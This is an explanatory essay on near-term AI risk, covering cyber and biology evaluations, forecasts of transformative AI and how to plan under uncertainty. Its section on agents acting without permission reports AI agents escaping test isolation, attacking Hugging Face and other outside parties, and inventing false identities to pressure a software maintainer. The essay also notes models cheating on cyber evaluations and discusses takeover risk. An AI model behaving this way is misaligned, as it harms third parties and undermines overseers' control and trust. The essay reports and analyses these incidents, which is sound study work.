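That list is a problem for their reply. A hospital protects itself by replacing old software, finding people who can run new security tools and changing how its staff handle updates. All of this is organisational adoption, which is slow according to their own theory. If attackers can use a new capability at once while many defenders need years, slow diffusion increases the danger. Fuzzers helped defenders partly because software companies adopted them, but many defenders, such as rural hospitals, are not software companies.

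### What the cyber tests measure

Much of the best public evidence on AI and hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023. It tests models on self-contained hacking exercises and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks this 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

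A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second range that every earlier model had failed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results along with a trend in models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every 8 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

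The evidence for the trend is weak at the upper end. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can hardly distinguish a very good model from a better one. Where AISI had no timed human attempts, most of the task lengths are experts' guesses. But AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which held the scores down.

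Broader measures also show fast progress. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software tasks, and AISI interprets the results as showing that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that limit. Epoch AI calculates that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026.

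Later models have gone further in cyber tests. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model broke through the protections of a web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. The company has some interest in describing its product as powerful, but this label also obliges it to add safeguards.

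Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities has some support here too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill increasingly arises as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a company cannot avoid the danger just by deciding not to build a hacking tool.

### Why capability is not the same as danger

A rising score shows what a model can do under test conditions. The harm also depends on who has access to the model, whether a person or the model itself attempts an attack, and how well the targets defend themselves. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with network access, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also found that its own cyber evaluations were open to cheating by the models in every case, so a raw score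 can overstate skill.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack in 60 per cent of attempts when nobody is watching. Now add a defender who has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, so the attack as a whole succeeds only

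0.60 × 0.19 ≈ 0.12

or 12 per cent of the time. Even modest vigilance removes four fifths of the danger from a single attempt.

But attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a defender who catches one attack will be on guard for the next, although the attacker can move to a different target. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long run on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

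DeepSeek V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and its developer can never withdraw it. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this interval to prepare. If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open model of similar skill would have been due between August and November. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match so large a jump. Still, a hospital that needs two years to replace its old systems cannot do it in seven months, so the replacement is already overdue.

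### Novices in the laboratory

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In one AISI study, people without expertise who had AI models were almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from scratch, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI tested this capability in a real laboratory. But someone who can write a feasible plan may still be unable to carry it out.

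Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the practical part in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of building a virus from genetic material. The main outcome, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was completion of the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed it, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

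The result is reassuring, but so few people succeeded (about four in one group and five in the other) that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

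These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that practical skill is a barrier. A fivefold gain in planning became at most a small gain in laboratory work. But the participants used models from mid-2025. They were also novices, so the trial gives little information about a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge. The barrier could also shrink, because better instructions, or a model that can identify what went wrong in an experiment from a photograph, might replace some of the skill that people now learn from a supervisor.

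### Agents that acted without permission

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions that nobody had asked for, before the public had access to the systems involved.

The largest case concerned Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that several of its models got around the controls separating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then parts of Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR's independent review found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files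 on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days.

A monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also reached the systems of other outside parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

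AISI had its own incident in the same month, and its *Incident Report* gives a better idea of how often such behaviour occurred. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, mostly in one sustained effort. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI thought that the outcome in several cases had depended on human alertness rather than any reliable technical barrier.

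Anthropic has described four further incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the connection was real. Anthropic then used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and reported finding none of comparable severity.

These incidents all took place in tests that encouraged hacking, with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off, so AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8 per cent, is not an estimate of how often an office assistant misbehaves. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

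People disagree about the lesson of the attack. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "normal accident" as sociologists do, to mean a failure that one should expect in a complicated, tightly connected system. One of the independent investigators was surprised, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the attack "a major warning shot", perhaps the last. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent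 behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

What happens next depends largely on what caused the incidents. If the cause was poor isolation, competent engineers can prevent most such incidents. If capable agents tend to look for forbidden ways to complete hard tasks, the problem may grow as they improve. Both explanations seem partly right, since better isolation would have stopped the attacks but would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. Some evidence suggests that newer models are no safer in this respect. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

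On either explanation, the incidents count against the claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. OpenAI's research model had no customers, and it could attack a company without any company first reorganising its work around AI. The damage was limited, so the incidents do not prove that the near-term danger is large, but they do show that it can arise before adoption begins.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made companies limit the models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face turned to Chinese models instead. The defender therefore had weaker tools than the attacker, the reverse of what happened with fuzzers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restrictions can weaken defenders, but it also suggests that defenders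 will not keep their advantage automatically.

### If AI speeds up AI research

AI could also become more dangerous without spreading further through the economy, if the companies that build it used it to build better AI. These companies are the first to use their own models, they can change their working methods in weeks, and their staff are unusually keen to try new ones. Thompson describes the fear of "recursive self-improvement", in which each model helps to make a better one, and cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60 per cent chance that AI will reach this threshold by 2028.

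AI companies report rapid progress in automating their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said that month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Anthropic's figure relies on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene.

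As in software engineering, the work that AI does not do limits the gain in speed. If AI did a share *s* of the work in no time at all, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 26 per cent, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is generous because it leaves out the time AI takes and the time people spend checking its results. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of Narayanan and Kapoor, states that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90 per cent of its own code. But writing code is only one part of research, so *s* would be lower than 90 per cent. The formula gives very large speed-ups only when AI can also choose the problems and judge the results.

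A gain in speed could still lead to further gains. Suppose better AI makes research 10 per cent faster, and each gain leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.3, the next gains are 3 per cent and 0.9 per cent, and the total levels off at about 14 per cent. If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it, such as a shortage of computing power. The dispute about self-improvement is largely about the size of *r*, which can't be inferred from the share of code or tasks that AI handles, because a company could automate nearly all its programming and still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

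AI agents still seem weak at choosing problems and judging results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Narayanan and Kapoor list the work under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", and the "yet" matters because two cases can't show how long a present weakness will last. The researchers may also have been hard to please, since they had already answered the questions in their own way.

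So the evidence supports some acceleration of AI research but not a runaway loop. Surveys of business adoption would be a poor way to detect such a loop, because a few companies could be improving their models very quickly while the share of firms using AI rose at its usual pace.

### Which dangers slow adoption delays

Slow adoption delays harms that depend on many organisations relying on AI. A hospital that has not bought an AI diagnostic tool cannot misdiagnose patients with it, and an employer who has not reorganised around AI has less reason to stop hiring. For these harms, slow change does imply small near-term danger, at least on average.

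Slow adoption protects less reliably against harms that reach people through personal use, which spreads faster than use inside firms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that the harmful effects of AI companions and flattering chatbots, including so-called "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. They add that many risks widely expected to be imminent have not appeared. Both observations are reasons not to treat any list of dangers, including this one, as complete.

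The risk of cyberattacks depends much more on what AI can do than on how widely it has been adopted. Attackers only have to wait until they can get a capable model, which takes months if open models keep up. The harm then depends on how quickly defenders improve. Accidents with unreleased agents can happen even sooner. AI already helps with planning biological attacks, but attackers still need materials and practical skill. Those obstacles may be lower for a trained attacker than the trial of novices suggests.

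The most extreme danger, that an AI system would outgrow every human defence within months, would probably require AI research to accelerate suddenly. Such an acceleration remains possible, and Clark's estimate shows that some people close to the work think it likely, but current measurements do not establish it. Either way, a school can reasonably wait a few years to find out whether AI tutors are any good, but its network security depends on what attackers can do this year.

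## Acting when nobody knows the date

To work out when a measure must start, a planner needs to know when it must be in place, and nobody knows that for transformative AI. Planning only for the likelier case, early or late arrival, is the usual response but a poor one, because it ignores the other case, no matter how likely that is. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of early arrival, and therefore prepares only for late arrival, has a 40 per cent chance of being unprepared.

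Ord argues in his March 2026 essay for Forethought that people should hold broad timelines, which spread the probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must think that most of them are wrong. This argument has limits, because experts who read the same evidence don't form their views independently, and some may know more than others. His other reason, which is easier to check, is that even the forecasters best known for a single year usually hold a broad range of dates.

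### One forecast, three dates

Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during that year. Forethought reproduces the forecast he held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every year, and people can summarise it in at least three ways:

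- The mode, or single most likely year, was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then.
- The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030.
- The 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The three summaries differ so much because the distribution has a long right tail. AI can arrive very late, but it cannot arrive before today.

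Ord also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The probability was 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for all later terms combined. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years. Someone who accepts it can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world within a few years and that it will probably take more than ten. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people emphasising different parts of similar distributions.

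### What each forecaster is forecasting

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. The survey asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, said 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, half of the 80 per cent.

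Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The later milestone is harder partly because it includes physical work, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions. Forethought notes that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within a five-year period.

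The AI Futures Project forecasts events inside AI companies. In its November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

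Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work used to be 2045, and Erdil now has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | November 2026 | AI can replace a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows down |
| AI Futures | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
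| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) |

Some of the 23-year spread comes from differing definitions, but Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about the same event. In their conversation with Patel, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, meaning that AI rapidly improves itself beyond any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

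### What changed in November 2026

The AI Futures forecast changed sharply after METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

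Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone contributes a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected it either.

The group had been revising its forecasts all year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The group became more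 confident just before its biggest revision, which is a good reason to think its ranges had been too narrow.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, made a similar shift. Speaking for himself in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He also thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, he had given 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. The two sets may not describe exactly the same level of AI, but a difference in definition is unlikely to explain so large a change. Christiano attributed the change to AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science and to the METR report, as quoted in thezvi's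 *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's report should change forecasts, because outsiders cannot check its central finding. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI published richer data on its own research later in November and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's internal figures with popular forecasts and finds that, between June and October, AI's time horizon on real research tasks at 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

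Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods share much of their data, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The METR report is good evidence that research at one company has sped up, but much weaker evidence for the runaway loop that an intelligence explosion requires. A planner should probably give 2027 more weight than in the summer, but far from all of it.

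### Two warnings and a volcano

Ord warns officials against using this uncertainty to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also consider no eruption credible.

The comparison succeeds against that mayor. A 20 per cent chance justifies any precaution that would prevent harm worth more than five times its cost, since

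0.2 × harm prevented > cost

Writing an evacuation plan easily passes this test, while moving the whole town might not. So the mayor must do something, but can't decide how much from the 20 per cent alone.

AI differs from the volcano in two ways. Volcanologists can compare the mountain's tremors with those before past eruptions, but nobody has seen transformative AI arrive. Companies and governments can also postpone AI, whereas the mayor cannot postpone an eruption. This second difference strengthens the case for acting, and it is why Christiano and the AI Futures group attach the condition that nobody slows down. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

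Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away. He thinks it will probably last until the events are upon us, when only hurried and blunt responses remain. Kokotajlo's earlier figures illustrate the problem. Suppose a planner had accepted them and waited nearly three years, until the current presidential term ended in January 2029, without such AI arriving. Dividing each remaining share by the 72 per cent left over shows that the planner would still face a 49 per cent chance of its arrival in the next four years, 18 per cent in the term after that and 33 per cent later.

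Evidence does arrive, as it did in November, but the forecasters still disagree. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil still thinks an intelligence explosion by 2029 is unlikely. Waiting for evidence can still be worthwhile for some measures, but a planner cannot count on the experts agreeing while there is still plenty of time.

### How much to give each case

Planners can replace "soon or late?" with a calculation. Suppose a project takes five years and becomes worthless if transformative AI arrives first. Ord puts the chance of that at about 20 per cent, so the project keeps

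(1 − 0.2) × its original value = 80 per cent of its original value

A quicker project would have to be worth more than 80 per cent as much to be the better choice. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, in which case losing a fifth of its value wouldn't change which one they should choose. Even if the chance were 50 per cent, a five-year project three times as valuable as the quick one would still have 1.5 times its expected value. After accounting for timelines and similar considerations, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stay with it about half the time.

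Ord's favourite example is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. He and the philosopher William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. This shows how much slow growth can add, but Ord chose a success. Many new organisations fade away whether or not AI interrupts them.

Early arrival can still deserve more attention than its probability suggests, because society would be least prepared for it. Suppose work aimed at early arrival is three times as effective in that case as other work is if AI comes late, and early arrival has a 20 per cent chance. The early case then earns this share of the weight:

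(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 43 per cent

The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Chance of early arrival | Weight if equally effective | Weight if three times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Whether a weight of 43 per cent justifies 43 per cent of the budget depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls. If every extra pound achieved as much as the last, the whole budget should go to the late case, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. Splitting the money makes sense because the tenth team working on a problem usually adds less than the first. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, the best split matches the weights, with 43 per cent for the early case and 57 per cent for the late one.

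Ord treats this as a decision about everyone's combined work, which he calls a portfolio. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival, while the people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. One person need not divide their time in the same proportions. Someone who can improve a company's security this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years can take it, as long as others cover the remaining scenarios.

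Work aimed at a late arrival also has to suit a different world. Ord points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, the current president will have left office, other companies may lead, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. By then, American limits on chip exports, meant to hold China back, could have pushed it to build a strong chip industry of its own. A plan that relies on friendly relations with today's leading companies is therefore useful mostly if transformative AI arrives early.

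Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 would allow, and also any plan that fails if 2027 passes without the crucial events. Few single measures could meet both requirements, but a portfolio of measures could.

### Does early arrival offer more leverage?

The threefold advantage in the calculation was only an assumption. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines whether such an advantage exists. "Leverage" here means how much good a given effort can be expected to do if AI arrives at a particular time. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

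Some people expect to have more leverage if the transformation comes early, because fewer others are preparing for that case and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought accepts both points but offers counterarguments. With more time, people who work on AI risk can train researchers, raise money and understand the problem better. The community many of them come from has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, it would be about three times as large after eight years. Money is also hard to spend well in a hurry, because new projects need staff who have not been trained yet.

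Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well. A society that avoids takeover could still suffer a coup, a war or an engineered pandemic, or commit itself permanently to bad values. Two people at Forethought separately estimated the chances of avoiding such failures if AI research is automated in 2027 and if it is automated in 2035, then multiplied the chances for each date together. By their estimates, a future without AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 case. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in that case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

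They also estimated that the 2035 future is worth 55 to 90 per cent more than the 2045 one, mainly because they expect China's government to have more influence by 2045. The upper figure appears to contain an error. One estimator's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, which lowers her estimate of 2035's advantage from 93 per cent to about 75.

These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. The two estimators differ about fivefold on how good the future is likely to be in the 2027 case (0.21 against 0.044), and they describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They say that doing the exercise on another day could have put 2027 first. Their practical advice relies less on the arithmetic. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on early arrival, and donors on dates nearer 2035. They tentatively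 recommend still later dates, such as 2045, for people trying to improve society in ways other than preventing a takeover.

### Can such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to much of this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they considered three ways to justify a probability of human extinction by AI. An insurer can count past cases, but here there are none. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory describes AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they argued that a precise number makes such judgement look more reliable than it is. They also held that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

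Their objection was about the probability of extinction, but most of it applies to dates as well. For example, a government that had written the AI Futures group's August forecast into law would have had to rewrite the law after the upheaval in November.

Defenders of forecasts can reply that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If it prepares only for late arrival, it is acting as though early arrival were very unlikely. They can add that a rough estimate is often enough. The five-year project that was three times as valuable as its quick alternative is worth starting unless the chance of AI arriving first exceeds two thirds. It is worth starting on both Ord's and Erdil's estimates, and even Kokotajlo's "over 50 per cent" before 2029 does not clearly rule it out. But sometimes a rough estimate is not enough. In the example where early work is three times as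 effective, the early case outweighs the late one only if its chance is above 25 per cent. Erdil's estimate is below 25 per cent and Kokotajlo's is above it, so the budget depends on a probability that nobody can establish.

Another reply is that past forecasts can be checked against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. Leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would take six months usually took six to eighteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to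 about 75 per cent. The most accurate forecast for this period would therefore have been between the superforecasters' and *AI 2027*'s.

This record is useful, but it covers test scores and similar measures over a short period. It is little evidence that anyone can date a transformation that has never happened. Policy also depends on harder, conditional questions, such as how much a particular law would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it on conditional questions about a year earlier, so skill at predicting events may not extend to predicting a policy's effects.

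The objection is therefore strongest against using one precise probability to justify a drastic measure, and much weaker against using a range of probabilities to justify precautions that take little money or effort. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support policies that work across a wide range of futures.

### When a named year passes quietly

Naming a year also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk. Ord observes that academics may mean the year as a median, but most listeners treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He predicted some of these complaints in 2027, because many newspapers had presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If transformative AI then came in 2035, the people who had warned about it might have lost their influence by the time others needed their advice.

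The November forecasts make the question of when to act more pressing. The AI Futures group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, so the chance that it won't is also 35 to 65 per cent. Christiano's forecast gives a one in three chance of superintelligence and a two in three chance of a year without it. If neither development happened in 2027, that would therefore be weak evidence against either forecast, and weaker still if companies had slowed down in response to the warnings.

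A simple calculation shows how much trust a quiet year should cost. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is well informed, so that the true chance is one in three, or an alarmist, so that the true chance is only 2 per cent. After a quiet year, the listener's confidence that the forecaster is well informed should fall from 50 per cent to

0.667 / (0.667 + 0.98) ≈ 40 per cent

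If the forecaster repeats the warning for three years and nothing happens, even a perfectly rational listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall to about 24 per cent. One false alarm should reduce that confidence only modestly, but repeated ones reduce it a lot.

Forecasters can limit the damage by stating the event, the range and the conditions each time. "A one in three chance by November 2027, if nobody slows down" is harder to discredit than "2027", but it makes a worse headline. Mother Jones opened its article with Kokotajlo's statement that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", and did not mention the 35 to 65 per cent range.

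## How early choices come to fix later outcomes

The early-choices argument is that some mistakes are harder to correct later than to avoid now. Where they are equally easy to correct later, waiting does little harm. The theory behind the argument comes from economists who wondered why whole industries keep using things that few people would choose if they were starting again.

The theory of path dependence claims more than that history matters. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that economists generally keep the term for processes in which a small early difference grows into a large later one. In many other processes, early differences fade. If a frost ruins the apple crop, the price rises, growers plant more trees, and after some years nobody could tell from the price that there had been a frost.

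Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows the other pattern. George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, and more than half of the world's routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although many engineers would prefer a wider one.

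*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) illustrates this process with an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from 50 to 67 per cent, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. Early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls at first. In this version, the shares settle at a level that nobody could have predicted. With stronger feedback, one colour takes over almost completely.

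### What makes a choice stick

The feedback usually comes from increasing returns, meaning that a thing becomes better or cheaper as more people adopt it. One cause is learning. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of real designs in the air. Another cause is the network effect, in which each user gains from having other users. For example, a railway gains when its neighbours share its gauge, because trains can run straight through.

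People also keep to a choice because they have already invested in it, as mill owners did with steam, but this alone holds them only until the equipment wears out. A choice lasts longer when parts have to fit together. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so a railway replaces each to match the other and keeps the same gauge even after all the original equipment is gone. Skills can have the same effect, because people are reluctant to relearn what they already do well.

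Institutions have their own versions of these mechanisms. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likens the codes and information channels an organisation needs to durable equipment. He also argues that shared expectations let people coordinate without anyone directing them. A rule can therefore survive mainly because everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

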